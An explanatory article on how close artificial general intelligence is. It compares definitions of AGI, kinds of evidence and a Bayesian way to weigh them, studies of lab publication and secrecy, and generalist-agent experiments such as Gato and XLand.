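# What research trends show about how close artificial general intelligence is

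## What "close to AGI" means and what would count as evidence of it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches people across most kinds of cognitive work. People usually contrast it with narrow AI, such as a program that can only predict the shapes of proteins. Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 article on military technologies. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001, and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book. At least one large company now uses the term in its mission statement, and governments and investors care how near AGI is.

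Most of what outsiders know about progress toward AGI comes from the leading laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models (chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). They publish papers, test scores and, lately, accounts of AI doing part of the laboratories' research. To conclude from this that AGI is close, a reader needs to know what AGI would be and how strongly a given finding bears on its arrival. People disagree about both. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can properly tell how close general intelligence is without clarity about how to measure it.

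### Four kinds of definition

The best-known definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, what a system gets done matters and how it thinks does not, and economic value offers at least a rough measure. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, compared nine definitions before proposing their own, and they found two faults with this one. Some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear price. A system also has to be in use before it produces economic value, so law or custom could delay the point at which a system that already has the ability counts as AGI. It is also unclear whether the definition includes physical work, which makes up much of paid work, though Morris and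 colleagues doubt that OpenAI had robots in mind, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. OpenAI itself now relies on the term less. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that its chief executive, Sam Altman, published that year deal less with a future AGI and more with the present.

Morris and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, preferred graded levels of AGI to a single threshold. They grade a system on performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it does that well). An "Emerging" AGI does about as well as an unskilled person, or somewhat better. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. "Expert" requires the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" means outperforming everyone, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel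 (2025) summarise the scheme in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. The comparison is with people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate adults, not the whole population. The range of tasks must include learning new skills but need not include physical work. In September 2023 the team rated the chatbots of the time as Emerging. The scheme treats generality more crudely than performance, because it classes every system as either narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts, and proposed five levels of generality instead.

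Another approach draws on human intelligence testing. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the breadth and depth of a well-educated adult's cognitive skills. It tests ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage and auditory processing. These come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human cognition behind nearly all major IQ tests. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and 100% signifies AGI. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57%. Hendrycks and colleagues state that the score measures human-level AI, not "economy-level AI", and does not directly predict automation.

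The total depends on how the ten scores are averaged. A system with full marks in nine abilities and none in the tenth gets 90% on a plain average, which sounds close to AGI, but zero on a geometric mean (the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together). *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequacy in every domain, because an extreme deficiency in one domain usually causes significant impairment in people. It also compares how models score under a range of averaging rules. Burnell and colleagues don't calculate a total. They would compare a system with a broad sample of adults who finished secondary school on each of ten cognitive faculties, and would treat a score below the sample's median on even one faculty as a significant weakness.

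In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. That efficiency is relative to what the system starts with (its priors), how much practice it has had (its experience), and how far the new tasks depart from that practice (generalization difficulty). He rejected skill itself as the measure because a developer with unlimited training data can make a system excellent at any number of tasks while leaving it almost unable to cope with a new one. By this definition, if two systems have equal priors and equal scores, the one that needed less practice is more intelligent. The ARC-AGI benchmarks, sets of unfamiliar puzzles that people find easy, grew out of this idea.

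A hypothetical system, trained on millions of records of each job, does most paid office work better than the people who do it today, but forgets by the next morning whatever a colleague taught it. It would be AGI under OpenAI's charter if office work makes up most economically valuable work and the system needs little supervision. It could score at most 90% on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, because long-term memory storage accounts for 10% of the score. Morris and colleagues would not call it general without evidence that it can learn new skills, and the millions of training records would count against it under Chollet's standard.

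The definitions also disagree about real systems. Morris and colleagues judged that OpenAI's definition best matches their Virtuoso level. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued in 2023 that the chatbots of that year were already AGI, in effect set the bar three levels lower, at Emerging. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used each family of definition to judge the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under a definition based purely on task performance but failed under the graded levels, the cognitive profile and the skill-acquisition view. It could not be judged under the economic definition because evidence that AI was replacing labour was lacking. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so newer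 systems could well change individual verdicts. They are less likely to make the definitions agree, because each measures a different quantity.

### Five kinds of evidence

Once AGI is defined, five kinds of evidence can help estimate how close it is, but none of them measures that distance directly.

Papers show what researchers worked on and chose to release. Using them to estimate how close AGI is requires assuming that published work is a fair sample of all the work, and that more work on a topic means more progress on it. The first assumption looks doubtful, because OpenAI wrote in the same charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing.

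An experiment on a particular system, such as one network that both plays video games and moves a robot arm, gives firmer but narrower knowledge. It shows what that system did on those tasks under those conditions. Researchers have to infer whether the method would still work with ten times as many tasks, or with tasks nobody picked in advance.

Test scores are a less direct measure of ability than they appear. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the score is the share of tasks a model completed with the help of its harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and a number of attempts. This makes it hard to tell how much of the score reflects the model's own ability, a problem Burnell and colleagues compare to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. They also warn that test questions may have leaked into training data, that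 tests may fail to isolate the ability they are meant to measure, and that models can give very different answers to the same task on different tries. Using a plot of scores over time to forecast progress also assumes that the trend will continue.

Some laboratories now report how their own staff use AI, including how much of their code it writes and how long the tasks they give it are. These reports are closer to practice than any test, but each describes a change in one organisation's habits, usually measured by that organisation itself. To conclude from this that AGI is close, one must also infer that the new habits speed up AI research and that the faster research will produce competence in other kinds of cognitive work, most of which bear little resemblance to programming.

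Forecasts differ from the other kinds of evidence because a person's forecast is direct evidence only of what that person believes, and a forecasting model's output is evidence only of what follows from its assumptions. Much of their content is also second-hand, since a panel that has read about benchmark results does not provide independent evidence of them. Using a forecast date to judge how close AGI is assumes that the forecasters are good at this question, and there is no earlier arrival of AGI to check them against.

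### How much a finding should change one's mind

Probability theory offers some discipline for all these inferences. Fix a definition and a date, so that "near" means, say, within ten years, and "far" means later or never. Before a finding comes in, a person holds certain odds on near against far (the prior odds). How far the finding should change them depends on how much more probable it is if AGI is near than if AGI is far. That number is the likelihood ratio:

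likelihood ratio = P(finding, if AGI is near) ÷ P(finding, if AGI is far)

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Here P is probability, and the posterior odds are the odds the person should hold afterwards. A ratio above one moves the odds towards "near", a ratio below one moves them towards "far", and a ratio of one leaves them unchanged. For example, a ratio of two changes odds of one to four into odds of one to two.

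A very impressive finding can have a likelihood ratio of almost exactly one, meaning that it is about equally likely whether AGI is near or far. Suppose a laboratory announces that its new model has beaten every earlier model on a famous mathematics test. The achievement may be real, but laboratories release stronger models every few months, train them on the kinds of problems that famous tests contain, and announce the results that went well. We would expect such an announcement nearly as confidently if AGI were forty years away as if it were four, so it should barely change anyone's estimate. It would be stronger evidence if a model learned an unfamiliar job in a week from the same instructions a new employee gets, and its developers had done nothing to prepare it for that job, because that would be surprising if AGI were forty years away.

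The strength of the evidence also depends on the definition of AGI. If AI took over most bookkeeping after heavy training on ledgers, that would be fairly good evidence under the economic definition but weak evidence under Chollet's.

If a finding is more probable when AGI is near, then a proper search that fails to find it lowers the odds that AGI is near. Multiplying the likelihood ratios of several findings is valid only if each ratio takes the earlier findings into account. Ten test records set by the same new model, for example, are mostly one piece of evidence. These probabilities are estimates, and two careful people may choose very different numbers, but writing the numbers down shows where they disagree.

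### Speed and distance

The main difficulty, even with good evidence, is that most trends in AI measure speed, such as how many points a score rises each year or how many months it takes for the length of task a model can complete to double. Estimating a date also requires knowing the remaining distance, and usually the scale has no endpoint that marks AGI. A perfect score on a benchmark doesn't establish that a system is AGI, and an open-ended index has no mark where AGI begins. Hendrycks and colleagues do supply an endpoint by stipulating that 100% on their scale is AGI, but an estimate of the remaining distance can be no more certain than that stipulation. The points on the scale may also differ in difficulty. If developers solve the easy items first, a system at 90% has more than a tenth of the work left.

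The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had a more radical doubt about whether success at simple tasks leads towards general intelligence at all. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) argued that early successes with such tasks had persuaded researchers that they could program any cognitive performance, because they believed that intelligent activities differ only in complexity. If the activities differ in kind, success at the simple ones is not partial success at the others. Dreyfus later compared this to a monkey that climbs a tree and claims progress towards the moon. Every branch brings the monkey nearer, and it may even be climbing faster and faster, but the method stops working at the treetop. The field's history gave him examples, such as the 1957 prediction by Herbert Simon, one of its pioneers, that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years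 for a computer to beat the reigning champion in a match, and that machine could only play chess.

Williams reviewed Dreyfus's book early on in The New York Review of Books and thought that past boasts and disappointments had less and less bearing on the field's prospects. He also mentioned that a chess program had by then beaten Dreyfus. Dreyfus replied in a letter to the magazine that Williams had overlooked his central concern. He wrote that he had given reasons why the failures came exactly where they did, and had not simply extrapolated from broken promises.

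A better reply is that Dreyfus's tree-climbing comparison fits less well when one system improves at many unlike tasks at once. The programs he wrote about were each built for one kind of task, and a stronger chess program did nothing for machine translation. Because a trick that suits one task would not improve the others, broad gains are more probable if some general ability is growing than if developers are collecting separate tricks. Morris and colleagues require AGI to combine generality with performance, which fits this reply but also limits it. They rejected the argument that the breadth of 2023's chatbots made them AGI, because a system that can write code or do mathematics but is not reliably correct does not yet perform well enough for its breadth to count.

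A defender of Dreyfus could still say that tasks that seem different to people may be similar for a machine. Exam questions in law and chemistry are both short texts with known answers, and training data contain many examples of each, so success at both may be a single narrow achievement. The reply from breadth is therefore only as strong as the tasks are varied. It would be strongest if the gains extended to learning, attention, metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking) and social cognition, but Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the existing tests of these abilities.

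## Publication records: what the laboratories publish and what they withhold

Counting papers is the simplest way to follow AI research from outside, and for about a decade one could reasonably assume that published papers were a fair sample of the laboratories' work. Large technology companies attracted academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing their breakthroughs, as Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* recounted in February 2024. By then the release of ChatGPT had sped up a commercial race, and top AI firms were asking employees to keep their results secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how much of this change shows up in the numbers.

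### What four counting studies found

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. The team found most of them in OpenAlex, an open database of research, by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer". OpenAlex has no papers from Anthropic, so the team added what Anthropic and OpenAI had posted on their own websites. These additions included research blog posts but not product promotion or system cards, the documents in which a company describes a new model and its risks. The team did not do the same for Google DeepMind or Meta.

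AI papers often have dozens of authors from several institutions, so counting a full paper for each institution would inflate the total. Strauss and colleagues instead used fractional authorship, which credits each institution according to its share of a paper's authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper and half of the citations. On this count, the companies produced 1,527 papers and the universities 3,578. Google DeepMind accounts for 969 of the company papers, Microsoft for 369, Meta and OpenAI for 64 each, and Anthropic for 62. Elsewhere, Strauss and colleagues give 1,272 for what seems to be the same company total, so these figures are less precise than they look.

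The study also found that output fell at several institutions between 2023 and 2024. Excluding Meta, it fell most at Google DeepMind, in both absolute and relative terms. Strauss and colleagues offer two explanations. Google DeepMind may be withholding papers for competitive reasons, and it has also changed from a pure research laboratory into the home of Gemini, Google's commercial model. But output also fell notably at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which have no such product to protect. Some of the decline may therefore come from the data, such as a delay before new papers enter the database.

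A larger count gives some support to that suspicion. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, examined all 56,800 papers in the main tracks of five leading AI conferences from 2014 to 2024. The total rose every year, including from 8,836 papers in 2023 to 12,026 in 2024, when the universities in the other study seemed to publish less. The two studies cover different institutions and topics, so this isn't conclusive. A language model classified every paper by whether at least one author worked in industry, and it was right about 96% of the time in a hand check of 160 papers. The share of papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has declined notably since.

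Industry's share of papers alone doesn't show that companies now publish fewer papers at these conferences, although Coakley and colleagues interpret it that way. The conferences published 4,695 papers in 2019 and more than two and a half times as many in 2024, so the number of industry papers would have fallen only if their share had dropped by more than about 60%. For example, if 30% of the 2019 papers (about 1,400) had an industry author, the 2024 share would have to be below 12% for the number to be lower.

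In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), Gnewuch, Ruas and their colleagues at Göttingen studied who funded papers rather than who wrote them. They searched the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences between 1998 and 2022 for corporate funders. Despite the title, they counted any funder that was neither public nor non-profit. The share of papers with such a funder rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. This decline, like the one after the peak that Coakley and colleagues found, began before ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022. The race that followed the release may have deepened the retreat from conferences, but it can't have started it.

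Gnewuch and Ruas suspect that companies were moving to their own websites and to preprint servers, where researchers post papers without peer review, because these are quicker and cheaper than a conference. Meta released the report on its LLaMA model only as a preprint, and OpenAI put its report on GPT-4 on its own site. The study has gaps, though. Its database did not include NeurIPS, the largest of the five conferences in the other count, and researchers employed by a company may not think to thank it for funding. Industry-funded papers were still influential, with a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers that named no funder.

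In a July 2026 preprint, *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*, Quentin Loisel, Alejandro Sandoval-Lentisco and John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor known for criticizing unreliable medical research, examined 317 AI "unicorns", private companies worth more than a billion dollars. They searched for papers on which a company researcher had a leading position, such as first author. According to Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*, 166 of the companies (52.4%) had none. Sixteen companies had produced 59.9% of the papers and received 92% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received 39.4%. The unicorns led 950 of the 919,486 AI papers published worldwide in 2025.

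The preprint also compares each company's valuation with its number of papers. The correlation was 0.017, where zero means no linear relationship and one means a perfect one. The preprint concludes that investors pay almost no attention to a company's academic record and rely on non-public information or other criteria. If investors do have non-public information about these companies' technology, paper counts don't help outsiders infer what it is.

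The study has large gaps as a measure of the leading laboratories, though. It covers only private start-ups, so it leaves out Google DeepMind and Meta. It includes journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints but not blog posts or technical reports, where many AI companies now announce their models, as 许 (2026) pointed out in a Chinese science newspaper, in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*. It also could not count work whose authors gave no affiliation or documents that circulate only inside a company, a limit that 장 mentions in *기업가치 10억달러 넘는 AI 기업 52.4%는 논문이 0편*. Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more papers that qualified, which is consistent both with doing little research and with doing a great deal but writing it up elsewhere or not at all.

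The four studies would also classify the same paper differently. A paper might have nine authors at a university and one, in the middle of the list, at OpenAI, with a government grant paying for the work. Coakley and colleagues would count it as an industry paper. Strauss and colleagues would give OpenAI a tenth of it, and the other two studies would give OpenAI nothing. Such papers aren't rare. In *Towards Industrial Convergence*, Houssard (2025) studied AI papers listed on Papers with Code, a website that links papers to their software, and found that industry authors appear mostly in mixed teams with academics. All four studies found that companies had a smaller presence in the conference and journal record by the mid-2020s than a few years before, or had hardly any to begin with, but they can't show how much research the companies were doing.

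### Why laboratories hold results back

A drug company can publish a discovery and still profit from it, because a patent protects the drug. AI companies gain much less from disclosure, as Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas told the Chinese newspaper. The usual cautionary example is Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google patented some aspects of the design, but Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta noted that nobody paid Google for it, and competitors built their products on the idea.

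In April 2025 Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported in the Financial Times that Google DeepMind had made its internal review of papers stricter, according to current and former researchers there. The company held generative AI papers it considered strategic for six months before release, and researchers often had to persuade several members of staff that a paper was worth publishing. Former researchers said the company was most reluctant to publish papers that competitors could exploit or that made Gemini look worse than other models. A person close to the company said it still published hundreds of papers a year. That is compatible with the researchers' account, since the rules concern which papers come out and when.

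Companies have also become less open about the models they sell. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, grades developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main model. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presented the result as evidence that the AI industry is withholding key information. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual statistical survey of the field, also found a decline in disclosure. The drop in the average probably overstates how much any single company changed, because the 2025 edition used new criteria and graded several companies for the first time.

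Developers were especially secretive about their training data and how much computing they used in training. Both matter for judging how close AGI is. Without knowing what was in the training data, nobody outside the company can apply Chollet's standard of efficient learning, or easily tell whether a model worked out a test problem or had been trained on it. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a model improved because of a better method or more computing if they don't know how much computing was used.

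Coakley and colleagues found that the published record has become more open. Between 2014 and 2024, the proportion of empirical conference papers that shared their code and used openly available data rose from 11% to 64%. Since 2018, papers with an industry author have documented their experiments more fully than purely academic papers on most of the study's measures. This is probably because companies have changed which papers they submit. Coakley and colleagues suggest that the papers companies still publish may be essentially academic research, done by people with academic habits, on material that no longer gives the company an edge. Companies can therefore become more open in the papers they publish while withholding more of their important work.

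### Why a falling count is ambiguous

Suppose a laboratory obtains 100 results in a year and publishes 60% of them. A few years later it obtains 150 and publishes 30%. Someone who counts its papers will find that they fell from 60 to 45, a decline of a quarter, although the laboratory's real output rose by half. The relation is simple:

papers published = results obtained × share published

The laboratory's results grew by a factor of 1.5 while the share it published halved, so its paper count fell to 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of its earlier level, and outsiders see only that fall. A laboratory that kept publishing 60% of its results but slowed to 75 results a year would also publish 45 papers. A falling count therefore fits both a slowdown and a hidden speed-up, and by itself it should hardly change anyone's estimate of the odds that AGI is near.

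Knowing roughly what share of its results a laboratory publishes does not help much. Suppose a former employee tells the outsider that the laboratory now publishes between 30% and 50% of its results. The 45 papers would then mean it produced between 90 and 150 results, which could be a slight decline from the original 100 or a large increase. No public source gives even a range this wide for a leading laboratory. The Financial Times report suggests that Google DeepMind's share fell, but it does not give the size of the drop.

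Laboratories also don't choose at random what to withhold. If a laboratory first withholds the results that competitors could use, its average published result becomes less impressive even while its work as a whole improves, so outsiders would underrate the laboratory. But companies have little reason to publish failures, and Google DeepMind is reportedly reluctant to publish comparisons that its own model loses. Readers who see only the successes would overrate the methods behind them. These two biases don't necessarily cancel out, and their relative size probably differs between laboratories.

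An embargo has a different effect, because the paper does eventually appear. Imagine a laboratory that finishes ten strategic papers a month and starts a six-month embargo in January. None of them appears before July, so it publishes 60 that year instead of 120. In each later year it publishes 120 again. The count halves for one year, although the laboratory does as much work as before and suppresses nothing. Comparing only two years, such as 2023 and 2024, can't distinguish such a delay from a lasting decline.

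The delay does more harm to anyone who uses the papers to judge what AI can do now. If some measure of ability doubles every four months, it nearly triples during a six-month embargo. The same embargo would hardly matter in a field where ability doubled every ten years. Writing the paper adds to the delay, as does peer review at conferences. By the time an embargoed paper on a language model appears, the laboratory may already have replaced the model.

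Growing secrecy is weak evidence that the laboratories are getting closer to AGI. A laboratory that believed it was near AGI would surely publish less, but so would one that expected only to sell a slightly better chatbot than its rivals. Secrecy can also conceal the lack of a result. Theranos, a blood-testing company worth $9 billion at its height, had no peer-reviewed papers to support its technology and turned out to be a fraud. Millions of people use the leading AI laboratories' products and can see that they work, but the comparison is still relevant to what the laboratories claim about systems that nobody outside can try.

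The argument from secrecy would be stronger if laboratories became more secretive as their systems became more capable, but the evidence for this is mixed. According to *Valgono miliardi, ma non pubblicano ricerche* (Grasso, 2026), Chinese companies publish more steadily than American ones. They also tend to release their models openly, while the main American laboratories withhold the details of their most capable systems. The Chinese companies may be open because they are behind and have less to lose. They may also be trying to win users from rivals with better-known products, in which case we can infer little from their openness about how close they are to AGI.

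### What publications can show

Publications are fairly good evidence of which topics a company is willing to discuss. Strauss and colleagues found that company papers on safety and reliability increasingly concentrate on testing models before release and on alignment, which means training a model to behave as its developers intend. Only 4% of all company papers dealt with high-risk uses such as medicine and finance, or with problems such as misinformation and false statements by the model. The papers included almost no research on the safety of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, even though companies had recently begun to sell many such products. The papers were therefore a badly misleading guide to how much effort the companies were putting into agents.

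Papers are much stronger evidence that a method works, provided that other people can repeat the experiment. The transformer is the clearest case. Google published the design in enough detail for others to build on it, and their work over the years has confirmed that it works. Coakley and colleagues estimate that independent researchers could have reproduced 64% of the empirical papers from 2024, up from 28% in 2014. Instead of repeating the experiments, they took two success rates from an earlier study and applied them to all 11 years. The rates were 86% for papers that share both code and data (six successes in seven attempts) and 33% for papers that share only data (five in fifteen). The estimate for tens of thousands of papers therefore depends on 22 attempts.

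Even complete documentation may not let an outside team reproduce the largest models, because the team would need the same amount of computing, which few universities can afford. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, told the Chinese newspaper that whether a company publishes in a journal or on a blog matters less than whether it releases enough code, data or model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) for others to verify the result. By that standard, a blog post with downloadable weights is better evidence than a peer-reviewed paper about a model that only its owner can run, although the counting studies would mostly rank the paper higher.

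A publication is sometimes direct evidence of capability, because it is itself the achievement. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model and described them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI had used the same model for its claim the previous month about the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations for fluid motion. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), the manuscripts include a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which are closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. They also include a proof of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, for one special class of geometric objects.

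Many of the manuscripts come with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem follows from its assumptions no matter who or what wrote it, and anyone with a copy can run the check again. A person still has to confirm that the theorem in Lean matches the one in the manuscript, since a small change in a definition can turn a hard problem into an easy one. A mathematician has to read the manuscripts that have no Lean proof, and OpenAI warned that these could contain errors.

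The 722 manuscripts are about eleven times the 64 papers that Strauss and colleagues credited to OpenAI for more than five years of generative AI research, and about three quarters of the 950 AI papers that all the unicorns together led in 2025. The subjects differ, so the counts aren't directly comparable. But the number of papers is now a less reliable measure of how much research people at a company are doing, because a model can produce several years' worth of manuscripts for a single release.

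The checking has already become contentious. By late October, a dispute among leading mathematicians over OpenAI and the Navier–Stokes problem had revived concern about whether scientific research can be trusted, according to a Greek news report, Enikos' *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026). The report links the dispute to the growth of AI-written papers, some with false references or falsified data, and to the need to keep human verification. Passing a check in Lean largely protects a proof from such falsification, but the check doesn't cover the commentary around the proof, including claims that a result is new or important.

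A correct proof of an open problem is better evidence of capability than a high score on a mathematics test. The answer can't have leaked into the training data if nobody had it, although the ideas needed to find it may have been there. But even 722 correct proofs would not show how reliable the model is, because its success rate would be about 90% if it attempted 800 problems and less than 1% if it attempted 100,000. The amount of computing per problem and the help that people gave also matter. Outside researchers could learn a good deal by testing the model on their own problems, but they can't do that while OpenAI keeps it unreleased.

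Success in mathematics is also limited evidence of ability in other cognitive work. A computer can check a proof, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts and reward the ones that succeed. No such automatic check exists for whether a manager handled a dispute well or a teacher explained something clearly. The 722 manuscripts are therefore stronger evidence about work that a computer can check than about work that it can't.

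A published result also shows only that an ability existed by the time of publication. OpenAI's model could do this mathematics by October 2026 but may have been able to months earlier, and Anthropic has also used models internally before any release. The absence of a published result is much weaker evidence. It counts against a capability only if a laboratory that had the capability would probably have announced it by now, which embargoes and stricter reviews have made harder to assume.

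## Generalist agents: experiments with one network that does many tasks

A generalist model is one network, with one set of weights, that does many different kinds of tasks. AGI would have to be a generalist in some sense, so many people take a demonstration of one network chatting, playing video games and moving a robot arm as a sign that AGI is closer. "Generalist" can mean that the network does many tasks it practised in training (breadth), that practice on some tasks makes it better at others (positive transfer), or that it learns a new task from little data. Breadth doesn't imply the other two, just as someone who has memorised phrasebooks in forty languages may be no quicker to learn another. Chollet's definition of intelligence and the graded levels of Morris and colleagues both require learning new tasks, so breadth alone is weak evidence of AGI by either standard.

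### How Gato turns everything into tokens

In May 2022 Scott Reed and colleagues at DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) presented Gato, which is still the best-known experiment in having one network do many tasks. Gato is a transformer, so it takes a sequence of tokens (small units of data, such as pieces of words) and predicts the next one. The design also allows tokens that represent data other than text.

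The team split text into word pieces and numbered them from 0 to 31,999. They cut each image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, put the squares in order like words on a page, and used a small extra network to convert each square into the kind of vector (a list of numbers) that the transformer uses for a word piece. Button presses were already whole numbers. Joint positions and movements vary continuously, so the team scaled them to lie between −1 and 1, divided that range into 1,024 equal bins, and numbered the bins from 32,000 upwards to keep them apart from text:

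token = 32,000 + ⌊1,024 × (x + 1) ÷ 2⌋

Here x is the scaled value and the half-brackets mean rounding down, so a movement of 0.5 becomes token 32,768.

For each moment of a task, the sequence contains what the agent observes, then a separator, then what it does. With the moments in order, a whole game becomes one long sequence that the network can learn from as it would from a document. In training, it predicted only the text and the actions, not the images or sensor readings. To play a game, Gato starts with a short recording of that game, which indicates the task, followed by the current screen. It produces an action token, ordinary software converts the token into a button press, and the next screen is added to the end of the sequence.

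Gato could process only 1,024 tokens at a time. If a game screen is divided into 20 image squares, each moment of play takes 22 tokens, including a separator and the button press, so the limit covers about 46 moments, or a few seconds of play. That was too little for Gato to learn a new task from examples in its input. The team instead had to fine-tune the network, which means training it further on demonstrations.

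Nearly all the recordings of games and robots came from other AI agents, most of which had learned by trial and error. Gato learned by imitating these agents, so another agent had to master each game before Gato could learn it.

### What Gato could do

Gato trained on 604 tasks. On more than 450 of them, it scored at least halfway between random play and the expert agent it imitated. The tasks are less varied than their number suggests, because about 250 of them take place in DeepMind Lab, a single simulated 3D environment. According to a post on the forum LessWrong, *a generalist agent new deepmind publication*, one agent supplied the recordings for all of these, without further training for each task. The post also expresses doubt that Gato could learn new tasks without examples of expert performance.

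Gato did worse than a specialist network at Atari games but about as well as one at stacking blocks. According to *One Model, Hundreds of Tasks*, Gato matched or beat the average human score in 23 of 51 Atari games. Reed's team also trained a network of the same size on Atari alone, and it beat the average human in 44. At that size, learning hundreds of other tasks seems to have taken capacity or practice away from Atari. When Gato used a robot arm to stack blocks with shapes it had not seen before, it succeeded in roughly 50% of trials, against 49% for a specialised model, so learning other tasks made little difference there.

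The main version of Gato had only 1.18 billion parameters because the team wanted it to control a robot in real time. Two smaller versions had 79 million and 364 million. With the same amount of training data, the larger versions did better, which is some evidence that a much larger Gato would do better still.

The team also held four tasks out of training: swinging up a pole on a cart, a simulated assembly task, collecting apples in DeepMind Lab, and the Atari game Boxing. They then fine-tuned several networks on demonstrations of each task: one already trained on all the data, one only on data from the same family of tasks, one only on images and text, and one with no earlier training. Earlier training generally helped, but not in Boxing, even though Gato had been trained on dozens of other Atari games. This weakens the case that training on many games produces a general ability to play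 games. Atari games differ greatly in appearance and in what the buttons do, so skill at one may be of little use in another.

### Was scale all that remained?

A columnist at The Next Web compared Gato to a games console that stores 600 games, rather than one game that you can play in 600 ways. Nando de Freitas, one of Gato's creators, replied on Twitter, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He thought larger and more efficient models, with better memory and more kinds of data, would deliver AGI. He also dismissed the old argument that AI needs built-in symbols, saying that symbols are tools that large networks can easily create and manipulate.

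The columnist answered that a general intelligence could learn to do new things without prior training, and that the Gato paper didn't show that Gato could. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, found Gato as unreliable as earlier systems, brilliant at some moments and completely uncomprehending at others. He called de Freitas's position "Scaling-Uber-Alles" but admitted that the name wasn't entirely fair, since de Freitas knew that making models bigger would not be enough.

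If de Freitas meant that a much larger Gato would become AGI, nobody has properly tested his claim. DeepMind's closest follow-up, *RoboCat* (2023), used Gato's training procedure and a network of the same size, but was trained on a narrower set of 253 tasks, all involving robot arms. If he meant everything on his list, which also included greater computing efficiency, "innovative data" and learning from both recordings and live practice, then almost any later advance would fit the claim. The enormous improvement in AI systems since 2022 is therefore only weak evidence for it.

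The critics' record is mixed too. The Atari results, especially the one for Boxing, fit the comparison with a games console. But the columnist also wrote that nothing in the paper was even a glance in the right direction for AGI, and feared that AGI was decades or even centuries away. Later robot models adopted one of Gato's central ideas, writing actions as tokens and letting a transformer predict them. Whether this leads to AGI is unknown, but it has been more useful than the columnist expected.

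### XLand and the forecast of two more papers

A year before Gato, DeepMind tried another way to build general agents. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents by trial and error in XLand, a simulated 3D world that can generate an almost unlimited number of games. Each game gives a player a goal, such as "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one", in a landscape of ramps and platforms, often with opponents or partners.

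Most randomly generated games are too easy or too hard to teach an agent anything. The software therefore tested each new game and kept it for training only if the agent rarely scored highly, the agent usually did better than a player who pressed buttons at random, and the random player did badly. As the agent improved, the games became harder. The team trained five generations of agents this way, and each generation after the first began by imitating the best agent from the previous one.

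The final agent scored in every test game that a human could solve, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag that it had never played. However, to score, an agent only had to meet its goal for one of the 900 time steps in a two-minute game. The share of time it spends meeting its goal is a more demanding measure. In a set of test games that the team designed by hand, the agent met its goal for an average of 585 of the 900 steps, which is at least 65% of the best possible result. This is good evidence of generalisation within XLand, but all the games combine the same three colours, four shapes and handful of relations, such as "near", "on", "holding" and "seeing".

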